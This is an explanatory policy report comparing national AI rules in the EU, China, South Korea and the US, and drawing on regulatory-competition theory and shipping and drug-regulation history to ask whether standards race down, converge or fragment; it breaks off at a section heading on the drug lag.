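# Differing national AI rules: do safety standards race down, converge or split?

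## What do national AI rules require, and how far apart are they?

Governments use laws, decrees and official standards to control how companies build, sell and use artificial intelligence. The European Union adopted a general law, the AI Act, in 2024. China regulates AI through a series of narrower binding measures. The United States has no federal AI law, though several states have passed their own. Large developers offer the same systems in many countries, so they are subject to several sets of rules at once. People disagree about whether the differences between these rules will lower safety standards, raise them or simply persist.

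Suppose a developer has trained one large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, and wants to offer it as a chatbot in Paris, San Francisco, Seoul and Shanghai. In Paris, the developer can launch it without official permission. But according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements on 2 August* (2026), the developer must document the model for the authorities and for firms that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training material, and tell users they are dealing with a machine. If the model is among the most advanced, the developer must also look for and reduce large-scale dangers.

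For AI developers in San Francisco, the binding rules come from the state. California's SB 53 imposes risk-mitigation duties on large developers, according to the University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths*. The federal government asks for early access to the most powerful models, but developers may decline. In Seoul, developers are subject to the AI Basic Act (also translated as the AI Framework Act), which South Korea finalised in January 2025. According to IAPP's *Global AI Law and Policy Tracker highlights and takeaways*, the Act strengthens transparency and safety requirements while also promoting the industry, for instance by supporting research.

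In Shanghai, developers must register a service with the authorities before its public launch if regulators think it can shape public opinion or mobilise society, according to Chee (2026), in *What are the emerging regulations to rein in AI harms?*.

### Possible outcomes and regulatory tools

In a *race to the bottom*, jurisdictions weaken their rules in turn, each to attract or keep business, until all are laxer than any would choose alone. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that Roberto Viola, who heads the European Commission's digital department, warned against such a race in the summer of 2026. In a *race to the top*, stricter rules spread because firms or governments elsewhere find it worthwhile to adopt them. One version is the *Brussels effect*, in which EU rules shape conduct abroad, de facto when firms apply them worldwide and de jure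 when other governments copy them. *Convergence*, the wider term, means that rules, or the practices they produce, grow more alike, whether stricter or laxer, so either race would end in it.

*Fragmentation* means that rules stay different, so a firm must meet several sets of them or serve some markets differently. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal* treats this as already settled and argues that companies that learn to navigate incompatible rules will shape AI's future. Different rules also allow *regulatory arbitrage*, in which a firm chooses where or how to do something so that a laxer rule applies.

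The tools matter as much as the outcomes, because two laws on the same subject can use very different ones. *Premarket approval* requires a company to get a public authority's agreement before selling a product, as with new medicines. *Conformity assessment* is a check that a product meets legal requirements. It may be done by the maker alone or by an outside body, such as one of the usually private notified bodies that certify products under EU law. *Incident reporting* requires a firm to tell an authority what happened after something has gone wrong. An *audit* is an independent examination of whether a firm has done what the law or its own promises called for. How much an audit restrains a firm depends on who sees the result and what they can do about it.

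Rules also differ in what triggers them. A *place-of-sale rule* binds whoever sells into a market, wherever the product was made. A *place-of-work rule* binds only activity on the jurisdiction's own territory, such as a clinical trial, a factory or a training run (the long computation in which a model learns). The AI Act is mainly a place-of-sale rule. Article 2, in the Emerging Technology Observatory's copy, begins with providers that place AI on the EU market. A Californian company that trains in California and sells in Paris is therefore covered, and would still be covered if it moved its computers to another country. The place-of-sale trigger also leaves a gap. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before bringing them to market, so a powerful model used only for those purposes falls outside the definition.

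### The EU AI Act

The Act sorts AI systems into four risk categories. Spam filters and AI-enabled video games are minimal risk, and their makers have no specific duties. Chatbots are limited risk and must meet transparency requirements. High-risk systems include software that sorts job applications and AI safety features in critical infrastructure. Their makers will have to keep activity logs that make results traceable and reach a high level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Act bans the top category outright, which includes systems that manipulate people, exploit their vulnerabilities in harmful ways or unfairly score them.

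The model in the example falls under a separate part of the law, the rules for *general-purpose AI models*, the Act's term for models that can perform many tasks and that other firms can build into many systems. The Act singles out some of these as having "systemic risk". It identifies them partly by the amount of computation used to train them, which serves as a stand-in for what they can do. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* explains that a model is included if its developer used more than 10^25 calculations to train it, though the developer may argue that the model poses no such risk, and the Commission can revise the criteria as the technology changes.

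Developers above the line have four further duties under Article 55 of the Act. They must evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including documented adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it behave dangerously). They must assess and reduce systemic risks at Union level. They must track serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. And they must protect the model and the machines that hold it against intrusion. The dangers the Commission lists include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattack and harmful manipulation.

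The developer runs the tests and writes the documentation itself, in a process unlike drug licensing. It may follow a code of practice to show that it has met its duties until Europe publishes a harmonised standard. This standard is a technical specification, and a firm that complies with it is legally presumed to meet the duties it covers. A developer that prefers its own method must satisfy the Commission that the method is adequate.

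The public check comes later, if the AI Office decides to start one. *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a law firm's bulletin from WSGR Data Advisor, reports that since 2 August 2026 the Office has been able to demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, require corrective measures and impose fines. Article 101 caps those fines at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with yearly revenue of €50 billion would risk up to €1.5 billion even if it earned little of that in Europe. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* lists the Act's other maximum fines as 7% of turnover or €35 million for a banned practice, and 1% or €7.5 million for misleading the authorities or a notified body.

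The EU AI Act's duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, a year before anyone could enforce them, and models already on sale by then have until August 2027 to comply. The high-risk rules, which are the part of the Act closest to a check before sale, were due in August 2026. Amendments that the EU published in July 2026 postponed most of them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety law, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

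### China, South Korea and Japan

China has no single AI law. Its Cyberspace Administration, supported by the police and market-supervision ministries, applies a cybersecurity law, interim measures on generative AI and a number of narrower rules, alongside non-binding technical standards. According to Chee, developers' main duties are to obtain training data lawfully, respect intellectual property in it, get people's consent before training on their personal information, label AI-generated content clearly, and keep their systems from producing prohibited material. Prohibited material includes pornography, violence and terrorism, as well as threats to national security and "fake and harmful information".

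That last group makes it hard to place China on a scale from lax to strict. According to eNCA's *US, China, EU* (2026), the state controls what AI generates much as it controls other online information, and the registration duty depends on influence over public opinion. A chatbot maker could find Shanghai the most demanding of the four cities because of what its model might tell users about politics, while a European official worried about biological weapons would ask different questions. Chinese leaders also speak of the dangers that concern Brussels. President Xi Jinping said in the summer of 2026 that AI should be "always under human control" and called for more laws, monitoring and early-warning systems. In September, China issued the third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which *Global Digital Policy Roundup* (Buza and Yönt Gökcen, 2026) lists among that month's main developments.

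South Korea, like the EU, chose a single framework law, but its law combines duties with support for the industry. Japan's national AI law is meant to promote AI. Whether a country has an "AI act" is therefore a poor guide to how much it restrains its developers.

### The United States

In the United States, President Biden's 2023 order required developers of the most powerful systems to share their safety test results with the government. President Trump scrapped it on his first day back in office. In June 2026, after the release that year of models capable of powerful cyberattacks, he issued an order setting up a voluntary system in its place, under which developers can give the government up to 30 days of early access to their most advanced models. Agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission still apply general law to software.

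On 29 September 2026 the heads of major AI companies signed an accord at the White House. According to the Digital Cooperation Organization's *Policy Tracker*, Meta, Nvidia, Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic promised internal oversight, teams to monitor safeguards, independent outside audits and board-level review committees. The companies carry out these measures themselves, need not publish the auditors' findings and face no penalty if they fall short. Trump called the pact "morally binding". The signatories may well keep to it, but it contains nothing a government could enforce. Congress has refused to override state AI laws, so developers are also subject to those.

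The table compares the rules in the three largest systems. State laws in the US come on top of the federal entries.

| Rules | Who they cover | When a check comes | Who performs it | Maximum penalty | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: general-purpose models | Providers that offer models in the EU, with more duties above 10^25 calculations | No approval before release; official checks at any time afterwards | The provider, then the AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
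| EU: high-risk systems | Providers and other operators | Before sale, by conformity assessment | The maker or a notified body | 3% or €15 million | December 2027; August 2028 inside regulated products |
| EU: banned practices | Anyone who sells or uses such systems | None: the ban is outright | AI Office and national authorities | 7% or €35 million | February 2025; ban on sexual-abuse and non-consensual imagery from December 2026 |
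| EU: disclosure and labelling | Makers and users of chatbots and deepfakes, among others | After release | AI Office and national authorities | 3% or €15 million | August 2026; machine-readable marks on older systems from December 2026 |
| China | Generative AI services; registration for those that can sway opinion | Before public launch, by registration | Cyberspace Administration, with other ministries | No single AI law sets one | Varies by measure; AI companions from July 2026 |
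| US: early access | Developers that volunteer | Before release, for up to 30 days | Federal government | None | June 2026 |
| US: White House accord | Companies that signed | No fixed point | Outside auditors and company boards | None | September 2026 |

The timing of a check is a poor guide to how strict a system is. European officials can fine a developer heavily but have no right to approve its model before release. American officials may see the same model a month early but, under the federal scheme, have no power to act against a company that withholds it.

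### Counting the requirements

Digital Policy Alert, an independent repository of policy changes in the digital economy, tries to cover more of the world than a comparison of three governments does. Its staff were monitoring more than 60 jurisdictions by the autumn of 2026, according to *Global Digital Policy Roundup* (Buza and Taha, 2026). They follow each measure from draft and consultation to adoption and removal, and they include guidance and enforcement actions as well as statutes. They work from official sources and review every entry in two steps.

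As of November 2026, the repository listed 1,756 developments in AI policy and divided 84 laws from 19 jurisdictions into 935 separate requirements. Of these requirements, 286 concern transparency and 232 concern safety, together 55% of the total. A 2024 study by Digital Policy Alert found that over half of the requirements in eleven rulebooks dealt with either compliance and transparency or standards for design and testing. The two sources use different categories, so their results do not establish a trend, but lawmakers seem to have kept returning to the same few subjects.

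In one respect this is convergence, because if five countries each ask a developer to publish how it tests a model, the developer can write the fullest version and use it in all five. But the same count also included duties to hold a licence, register with an authority or operate locally, which no international framework contains and which a company must meet separately in each country that imposes them. Registering in Shanghai does not meet a requirement to register in Seoul, and a company must set up in both countries if each government wants part of its operation on their own soil. Such duties may be few beside the hundreds on transparency and still account for much of what a company experiences as fragmentation.

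AI laws are only part of the regulatory burden. The 2024 study found that governments draw on ten policy areas to regulate AI, including consumer protection, data governance and content moderation. In August 2026, for example, ChatGPT became the first chatbot on the EU's list of digital services that face closer scrutiny under the bloc's online content rules.

### Why the same topic need not mean the same strictness

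A count gives every requirement the same weight, so a duty backed by a fine of 3% of turnover counts as much as one that a company can meet with a paragraph on its website. In its 2024 work, Digital Policy Alert used the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, as a common yardstick and found that governments put the same principle into practice through different requirements.

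China, the EU and the US all worry about children who grow attached to AI companions, chatbots that play the part of a friend or partner. By the autumn of 2026, however, only China had binding rules specific to AI companions at the central level. Its rules, which took effect in July 2026, require providers to verify ages, interrupt long sessions with compulsory breaks, remind users that the bot is not a person, limit minors' time and refuse them intimate virtual relationships. The EU has a similar aim, but had only proposed that chatbots must not "simulate interpersonal relationships in ways that create emotional dependency". The White House's policy framework suggests tools for parents, and features that lower the risk of self-harm and sexual exploitation. Binding US rules on AI companions come from individual states, including California and New York.

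Labelling rules differ more subtly, in their exceptions. Chee describes China as having a general duty to label AI-generated content clearly. In Europe, the duty to label text covers only text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, and it does not apply if a human has reviewed the text or taken editorial control, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more transparent AI* (2026). Under that rule, a newspaper that drafts articles with AI and has an editor review them would not have to label them for European readers.

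*AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), a paper from the research centre CERRE, finds that the US, China, the EU and the middle powers pursue the same main objectives, from preventing harm to industrial policy and national security, but rank them differently and change the ranking over time. The common objectives would explain why their rules overlap in subject, but that overlap doesn't show which objective a government will put first when two conflict. In September 2026, twenty governments and the EU adopted a joint declaration, A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which refers to the most capable models. Their agreement that control is needed likewise leaves open how much each government will impose on its own companies.

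The EU's AI Act can bind unequally even though its text is identical everywhere, because 27 national administrations apply it. The AI Office enforces the rules on general-purpose models for the whole Union, but national authorities handle most other systems. Schrepel (2026), in *One AI Act, twenty-seven administrations*, mapped member states' AI laws and bills since 2021 and found that more than half of these measures apply the AI Act. He concludes that enforcement now tests the single market more than national rules do. Member states had until August 2025 to designate their supervisors. About a year later, the Future of Privacy Forum could name only five that had notified the Commission of a definite contact point (Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania) and three more whose choice awaited a final national decision.

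## When does competition between jurisdictions lower standards, and when does it raise them?

Jurisdictions begin to compete when something valuable, such as a factory, a company's registration or an export order, depends on whose rules apply. Otherwise, two countries can keep different rules for decades without either affecting the other. Economists and lawyers have disagreed since the 1950s about whether this competition raises or lowers standards, and one of the earliest theories is the most favourable to competition.

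### Choosing a government by moving

The economist Charles Tiebout's *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (1956) is about local services such as parks and police, and hardly covers regulation. Economists of his day had concluded that no market could reveal how much of a public good people want, because each person has a reason to understate their demand and let others pay. Tiebout argued that people reveal it when they choose where to live. A family that moves to a suburb with good schools and high taxes shows that it wants the schools enough to pay for them. With enough suburbs to choose from, every family can find one close to its wishes, and officials whose town costs more than similar ones soon lose their jobs.

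Defenders of regulatory competition extend this reasoning from local services to rules. If jurisdictions offer different rules and people can choose among them, the rules should come to suit the people who live under them. On this view, lasting variety is the best outcome, so a follower of Tiebout has no reason to see fragmentation as a failure.

Tiebout's result depends on seven assumptions. He assumed that people can move freely, know how communities differ and have many to choose from, and that jobs do not tie them to a place (he imagined everyone living on dividends). He also assumed that no community's services help or harm its neighbours, and that each community has an ideal population, fixed by something like the length of its beach, and tries to reach it.

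Tiebout recognised that towns can affect their neighbours, contrary to his model's assumption. A town benefits if the next town sprays its trees against Dutch elm disease, and suffers if the next town has poor policing. He thought that large effects of this kind might justify some form of integration, and gave state police forces and the FBI as examples.

His setting also has a feature he had no need to list, which is that whoever moves lives with the result. Parents who choose a cheap town with poor schools send their own children to those schools, but when a company chooses a lax jurisdiction, the consequences may fall on workers, customers or investors who had no say in the choice.

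An American company can take its charter, the legal document that creates it, from any state and then do business in all the others. According to *Dynamics of Regulatory Change* (Vogel and Kagan, 2002), states relaxed their chartering rules to attract the revenue, and Delaware won with the rules most favourable to managers. In 1974 William Cary, a law professor, criticised Delaware's part in what he called a "race for the bottom" in the protection of shareholders against abuse by managers (Ahdieh, 2012). Three years later another legal scholar, Ralph Winter, concluded that the same competition gives shareholders precisely what they want.

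Winter's conclusion holds only if investors can judge a state's law and will pay less for shares in a company that has chosen a bad one. Managers would then have a financial reason to avoid laws that let them mistreat shareholders. If investors can't tell, or don't look, Cary's account is more plausible. Both men agreed that companies could move and that states wanted their business, but they disagreed about whether the people at risk could see the risk and make somebody pay for it.

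Delaware is also an unusual case. Romano, a Yale law professor, points out that other countries with federal systems of corporate law have no similar state. Vogel and Kagan cite the political scientist Miles Kahler's observation that if a race to the bottom had ever finished, Delaware and the tax havens would no longer stand out, because everyone else would have matched them.

### A race in numbers

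A simple example shows how a race could work. Suppose two countries share an industry worth 10 a year in wages, profits and taxes. If their rules are equally strict or equally lax, each gets 5. If only one is lax, firms drift towards it, and it gets 8 while the strict country keeps 2. Lax rules also cause harm, such as accidents or pollution, which costs a lax country 2.

If country B is strict, country A gets 5 by being strict too and 8 minus 2, or 6, by relaxing its rules. If B is lax, A gets 2 by staying strict and 5 minus 2, or 3, by relaxing. A therefore does better by relaxing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both relax and still split the industry evenly, so neither gains business, but each takes on the harm and ends with 3 instead of 5.

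If both countries promised to stay strict and kept the promise, each would get 5. But either could get 6 by breaking it, so the promise is weak unless each can check on the other.

If the harm rises from 2 to 4, a country that undercuts a strict neighbour gets 8 minus 4, or 4, which is less than the 5 it had before. If the neighbour is already lax, joining it brings 5 minus 4, or 1, while staying strict brings 2. Both countries therefore stay strict. Relaxing always brings in 3 of extra business, by raising a country's share from 5 to 8 or from 2 to 5, so a country will relax its rules if doing so causes it less than 3 of harm.

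A country may suffer much less harm than it causes. If the total harm stays at 4 but half of it falls across the border, as it might with a polluted river, a country that relaxes alone has 8 minus 2, or 6, and its strict neighbour has 2 minus 2, or 0. The race then returns. When both are lax, each has 5, less 2 from its own laxness and 2 from its neighbour's, which leaves 1. That is worse than where the original race ended, but neither country will go back to strict rules alone, because it would then have 0.

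So far both countries have used place-of-work rules, which a firm could escape by moving. Under place-of-sale rules, a firm cannot escape by moving, so the industry stays divided 5 and 5. If A relaxes its rule while B stays strict, and half the harm still crosses the border, A is left with 5 minus 2, or 3. If B is already lax, A has 3 by staying strict and 1 by relaxing its rule too. A therefore loses 2 by relaxing its rule, whatever B does, and gains no industry in return.

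| Version of the game | Both strict | One lax, one strict | Both lax | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place of work, harm of 2 at home | 5 each | Lax 6, strict 2 | 3 each | Both relax |
| Place of work, harm of 4 at home | 5 each | Lax 4, strict 2 | 1 each | Both stay strict |
| Place of work, harm of 4, half of it abroad | 5 each | Lax 6, strict 0 | 1 each | Both relax |
| Place of sale, harm of 4, half of it abroad | 5 each | Lax 3, strict 3 | 1 each | Both stay strict |

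The last line makes place-of-sale rules look slightly better than they are, because it assumes that countries gain from lax rules only by drawing business from abroad. Real governments may also relax rules so that their own people get products sooner or more cheaply. If that were worth 3 to each country, both would relax even under a place-of-sale rule, and each would end with 4 (5 plus 3, minus the 4 of harm). Each would be ignoring the harm it does to the other, which was Tiebout's elm-disease problem. A place-of-sale rule removes the competition for business but doesn't solve that problem.

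It also allows every market to set its own requirements, so reducing regulatory arbitrage can increase fragmentation. Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, expects governments and companies to face this trade-off over AI.

### How much business really moves?

The most doubtful number in the game is the 3 assigned to the business that lax rules attract. Vogel and Kagan reviewed the research on environmental rules, where campaigners had most feared a race, and the studies they cite agree that such rules have little influence on where firms locate. David Wheeler, a researcher who worked with the World Bank, found that the air had become much cleaner in the major urban areas he studied in China, Brazil, Mexico and the United States. If countries were racing to the bottom, decades of freer trade and investment should have made it dirtier.

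Part of Wheeler's explanation is that pollution control costs most firms too little to justify moving. Debora Spar and David Yoffie identified four conditions that would have to hold for multinational firms to drag rules down: the products or their main inputs are much the same everywhere, costs differ greatly between countries, firms have little money sunk in their present sites, and moving is cheap. An industry rarely meets all four. Steelmaking, for example, meets the first but not the third, because its furnaces cannot be moved.

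These findings are strong evidence against a general race to the bottom, but competition could still stop standards from rising as far as citizens want. Even as air becomes cleaner, governments may refuse to adopt stricter rules because ministers fear losing factories, whether or not that fear is justified. Vogel and Kagan call this possibility a "political drag effect" and concede that it is hard to measure, since nobody can observe the rules a country would have adopted in a less connected world. The political scientist Gareth Porter suspected that the drag was strongest among rapidly industrialising countries, which compete with one another and leave their rules "stuck at the bottom", but he had no systematic evidence.

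### Why exporters sometimes ask for stricter rules

The game can explain why strict rules survive but not why they spread. David Vogel proposed an answer in his 1995 book *Trading Up*, and named it the California effect after the state whose car-emission limits other places followed. When a large, rich market sets a strict standard, foreign firms that want to sell there redesign their products. They would then like to make only one version, and they would like their competitors at home, who haven't paid for a redesign, to face the same cost. So they ask their own government to adopt the foreign standard.

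Firms that benefit from strict standards often have environmental groups on their side. Political scientists call such an alliance "Baptists and bootleggers", after the preachers and illegal distillers who both had reasons to want a ban on legal alcohol. The lawyer Peter Swire added that example also pushes standards up, because once firms meet a standard in one place, firms elsewhere can't easily argue that nobody can meet it at a reasonable cost.

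Cars provide the best evidence. Saikawa (2013), in *Policy Diffusion of Emission Standards*, studied when 129 countries adopted car-emission standards over two decades and found a race to the top among poor countries as well as rich ones, driven by pressure from importing countries as governments tried to keep their industries competitive abroad. *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?* examines who sells to whom and finds that developing countries that export cars and parts to stricter markets tend to have stricter standards themselves. Both results are statistical associations between countries, but they fit Vogel's mechanism well and are hard to explain as a race to the bottom.

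Vogel acknowledged that the effect may be largely limited to standards for products. A customs officer can test a car's exhaust, but, as the political scientist Fritz Scharpf observed, steel from a dirty furnace is indistinguishable from steel made with the best emission controls. The buyer's country therefore has no obvious reason to refuse the steel, and the steelmaker has no reason to install the controls to sell there.

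Jonathan Golub's study of the EU, reported by Vogel and Kagan, found different patterns for product and production standards. When Germany, the Netherlands and Denmark set strict product standards, goods from less green member states could not easily enter their markets, and the EU often responded by raising the standard for everyone. EU standards for production, such as those on emissions from large industrial plants, tended to settle near what most members already did. The rise in product standards required EU institutions with the power to impose a common standard, as well as market pressure.

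Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a ‘California effect’ in US environmental policymaking?*, compared what US states spent on reducing pollution from 1977 to 1994 and found that California had at best a minor influence on the others. A similar limit may explain this result. California led on cars, which people buy across state lines, but the study measured total spending on pollution control, much of which has nothing to do with the standards a product must meet to be sold in California.

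A country can make access to its market conditional on how goods are produced. In the 1990s the European Community, the EU's forerunner, used access to its fur market to press other countries over leg-hold traps. The pelt of an animal caught in such a trap looks like any other, so this was a rule about production, though it applied at the point of sale. Canada tightened its rules, and the United States made small changes. Europe's ban on beef from cattle treated with hormones was less successful. American farmers lost an important export market, but the US government did not change its rules, because doing so would have cost farmers far more than the change in trapping rules cost trappers. Greenhill and his co-authors find the same kind of influence in labour rights, where a country's treatment of workers follows that of the countries it exports to and depends less on its overall openness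 to trade.

A place-of-sale rule can therefore change how a foreign factory operates. Whether it does depends on what lawmakers make a condition of sale, whether anyone can verify that the condition is met, and how much the exporter would have to change.

### The Brussels effect

In Vogel's account, exporters eventually change the law at home. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, noticed that this last step often doesn't happen. The Brussels effect then remains de facto, meaning that firms change their practices while foreign laws stay the same. Bradford (2012) argued in *The Brussels Effect* that the EU can set global standards this way without negotiating with anyone. A shorter version, *Exporting Standards* (Bradford, 2014), sets out five conditions that must all hold for this to happen.

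To raise standards elsewhere, a jurisdiction must have a large market, or firms will choose not to sell there. An EU directive on recycling old cars changed what Korean and Japanese manufacturers did, but had little effect on American ones, which sold almost no cars in Europe. The jurisdiction must also be able to enforce its rules, which requires expert staff and the power to shut out firms that disobey. Finally, it must want strict rules, since a company that meets the strictest standard usually meets the laxer ones too. The United States played this role in consumer and environmental protection until the 1980s, when Europe began to overtake it.

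The fourth condition is that the rule applies to something that cannot leave, which Bradford calls an inelastic target. Europe's consumers will stay in Europe whatever the EU requires of toys or food, but capital, a company's place of incorporation and a ship's flag can all move. The rows of the game differ in the same way. A rule on consumer goods binds the firm wherever it goes, while a high tax on financial trading may push the trading elsewhere.

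These four conditions make companies obey EU rules in Europe. Companies obey them elsewhere only if keeping separate versions for separate markets is impossible or not worth the expense, a fifth condition that Bradford calls non-divisibility. Suppose a toy maker sells in Europe and in a laxer country. Each year, safer plastic would add €1 million to its costs in the laxer country, and a second production line would cost €3 million. The firm will use the safer plastic everywhere. If the second line costs only €500,000, the firm will make a different toy for each market. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022), which adapts the theory to AI, calls the expense of keeping separate versions the cost of differentiation.

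Legal or technical obstacles may also prevent a company from offering separate versions. In 2001 the EU blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell. Both companies were American and the American authorities had cleared the deal, but the EU's decision stopped it everywhere because two firms cannot merge on one continent and remain separate on another. Google had to adjust its data practices globally because it could not easily isolate the data it collected in Europe. Bradford notes that such technical obstacles may not last, since a company that dislikes a rule has a reason to invent a way of separating its markets. Film distributors did so by putting region codes on DVDs. Other practices are already easy to vary by country, such as the holidays an employer gives its staff.

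Most of Bradford's evidence consists of cases in which firms adopted EU rules, so it is better evidence that the mechanism exists than of how often it works. The conditions also predict when the mechanism will fail. A firm that can cheaply separate its markets will follow the strict rule where it must and the lax one elsewhere, resulting in fragmentation.

### When large markets disagree

Bradford's account gives diplomacy little role, whereas Daniel Drezner argues in *All Politics Is Global* that large markets set the world's rules only if they first agree with each other. In a 2007 summary of the book for Cato Unbound, he calls a concert of great powers, by which he then meant the United States and the EU, both necessary and sufficient for effective global regulation. Whether they agree depends on how hard it would be for each to change its existing rules. Change is hardest in industries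 that cannot easily move, such as farming, because people who cannot leave lobby instead.

Drezner and Bradford both use genetically modified crops as a test of the two theories. Drezner sees a stalemate in which America and Europe kept opposite rules, neither persuaded the other, and the rest of the world split between them. Bradford points out that an American farmer who wants to sell ordinary maize to Europe must keep it apart from modified maize in the field, in storage and in transport, and prevent pollen from drifting between them. Some farmers have found this too much trouble and plant only crops that the EU has approved, wherever they intend to sell them.

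These accounts are compatible, since Drezner describes what governments did and Bradford describes what some growers did. Practices can converge even when laws still differ. But the growers can change back if separation becomes cheaper, so this kind of convergence is less secure than a shared law.

Rules can tighten even when business is mobile. Money moves more easily than farms or furnaces, yet rules on how much capital banks must hold became stricter across many countries in the late twentieth century. Beth Simmons, in an essay in Vogel and Kagan's collection, explains that other countries had a reason to copy the leading financial centre because a reputation for sound banks helped them attract capital. Philipp Genschel and Thomas Plümper add that a few countries could benefit from a common standard even if nobody else joined, and that the benefit grew with each new member. Neither was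 true when the European Community tried and failed to agree on a tax on interest payments. A handful of members could not gain by acting alone, and those that stayed out lost nothing.

An agreement may also achieve very little. Cato Unbound's *Globalization and Global Governance* (2007), a response to Drezner's essay, highlights his term "sham standards" for international rules too loose and ambiguous to have any real effect. Governments that disagree about how strict rules should be can still sign a vague text. Drezner expected such manoeuvring to increase, and in another Cato Unbound piece (2007) he predicted that a growing number of great powers would create more international bodies and choose among them.

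### Ships, flags and ports

Merchant shipping has had both a race to lower standards and a partial remedy. Every ship is registered in a country, flies its flag and comes under its rules, but the owner need not live there. *The Impact of the Flag of Convenience Regime into Shipping Industry* (Pham, 2024) lists the reasons for choosing a foreign flag, often called a flag of convenience: lower running costs, less tax, weaker labour and environmental rules, and freedom to hire cheaper crews. Some governments sell registration to owners who want to escape their own country's rules.

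A shipowner can change a ship's flag with paperwork while the ship goes on carrying the same cargo between the same ports, so the flag is tied neither to the place of sale nor, strictly speaking, to the place of work. It behaves like the place-of-work rule in the game, but moving costs almost nothing, and most of the harm from a badly run ship falls on somebody other than the country that registered it.

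In March 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz*, an oil tanker registered in Liberia, lost its steering, ran aground off Brittany and broke into three parts, spilling more than 220,000 tons of crude oil. Deutsche Flagge's *History • Mission*, an account by Germany's flag authorities, attributes the accident to the failed steering gear, poor monitoring of the ship's condition, an inadequately trained crew and weak safety management. Flag states are supposed to check these things. The oil polluted beaches in France, although it was Liberia that had registered the ship and collected the fee.

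European governments could not make Liberia set stricter standards for ships under its flag, but they controlled their own ports. A tanker's owner can choose any flag but has to deliver the oil where the buyers are. In January 1982, fourteen European countries signed a memorandum in Paris under which they inspect foreign ships in their ports, effective that July. The agreement covers safety of life at sea, pollution, and living and working conditions on board, according to the Paris MoU, the organisation that grew out of it. Inspectors can detain a ship that fails. It helped that fourteen countries acted together, because some owners might have avoided a single country's inspections by unloading in a neighbouring one.

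The ports also made the quality of a flag visible. The International Chamber of Shipping's *Shipping Industry Flag State Performance Table* (2018) describes how the Paris authorities, their counterparts in the Tokyo agreement and the US Coast Guard all target flags according to the deficiencies and detentions recorded against their ships. An owner who picks a flag with a bad record can therefore expect more inspections and delay. In the game, the lax country's payoff of 8 shrinks because its reputation now causes problems for its customers.

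The remedy works only while ports have leverage over a ship's owner. Owners who are about to scrap a ship often register it one last time, and the NGO Shipbreaking Platform's *Flags of Convenience* finds that St Kitts and Nevis, Comoros and Palau are far more popular at this stage than during a ship's working life. These registries compete by offering cheap "last voyage" packages and do not require the owner to set up a shell company. The Paris authorities have put all three flags on their grey or black lists, but this does little to deter the owner of a ship about to be broken up on a beach, because the ship will not need to enter a European port again.

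### Conditions to test

The theories and cases suggest five conditions that affect whether competition lowers or raises standards. These conditions can have opposite effects in the same case. Bank capital was highly mobile, which should have lowered standards, but investors valued sound banks, and standards rose. The table gives each condition's predicted effect and the evidence that would count for or against it.

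| Condition | Standards tend to fall when | Standards tend to hold or rise when | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the rule is tied to | It applies where firms work or register, and they can move cheaply | It applies where they sell, or at a port they must enter | Whether business moved after rules diverged |
| Market size | Firms can do without the strict market | The strict market is too valuable to leave, and its officials can shut firms out | Whether firms complied, withdrew or delayed |
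| Cost of separate versions | Separate versions are cheap, so the strict one stays in the strict market | One version for all markets is cheaper | Whether buyers in lax markets got the stricter product |
| Who bears the harm | It falls largely on people in other countries | It falls on the lax country's own people | Where the injuries, losses or spills occurred |
| Whether quality can be observed | Buyers and inspectors cannot tell good from bad, so laxness costs no sales | They can tell, and they avoid or penalise the bad | Whether a poor record cost anyone business |

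## How did drug regulators come to use the same standards?

The United States, the European Union, Japan and China all require approval before a new medicine can be sold. As with any place-of-sale rule, each can set its own requirements, and for decades the requirements in the large markets differed. Regulators there now require much the same evidence. Governments tightened their rules after a disaster, argued over the drawbacks of the tighter rules, and then negotiated common standards with each other and the industry.

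### Thalidomide and the law of 1962

In 1957 the West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative, and doctors in dozens of countries gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. It caused severe birth defects, often missing or shortened limbs, in about 10,000 babies before the company withdrew it in late 1961. In 1960 an American firm had applied to sell it in the United States, where the law let a company sell a drug unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected within 60 days. Frances Kelsey, who handled the application at the FDA, kept objecting that the safety data were inadequate, and the drug never went on general sale in the United States.

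Congress responded in 1962 with the Kefauver–Harris amendments. A company now needed the FDA's positive approval and had to show that its drug was effective as well as safe. Thalidomide was an effective sedative, so requiring proof of efficacy alone would not have kept it out. Senator Estes Kefauver had been campaigning mostly against high prices and worthless products, and the disaster won his bill the votes it needed. The FDA usually required two convincing trials as proof of efficacy, a convention that Pharmacally's *One High-Quality Trial, Not Two* traces to these amendments.

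Britain set up a committee to review new drugs in 1963, and in 1965 the European Economic Community required its members to authorise medicines before sale. Rules became stricter on both sides of the Atlantic without any exporter asking for it, after lax rules had harmed children in the countries that had them.

### The drug lag

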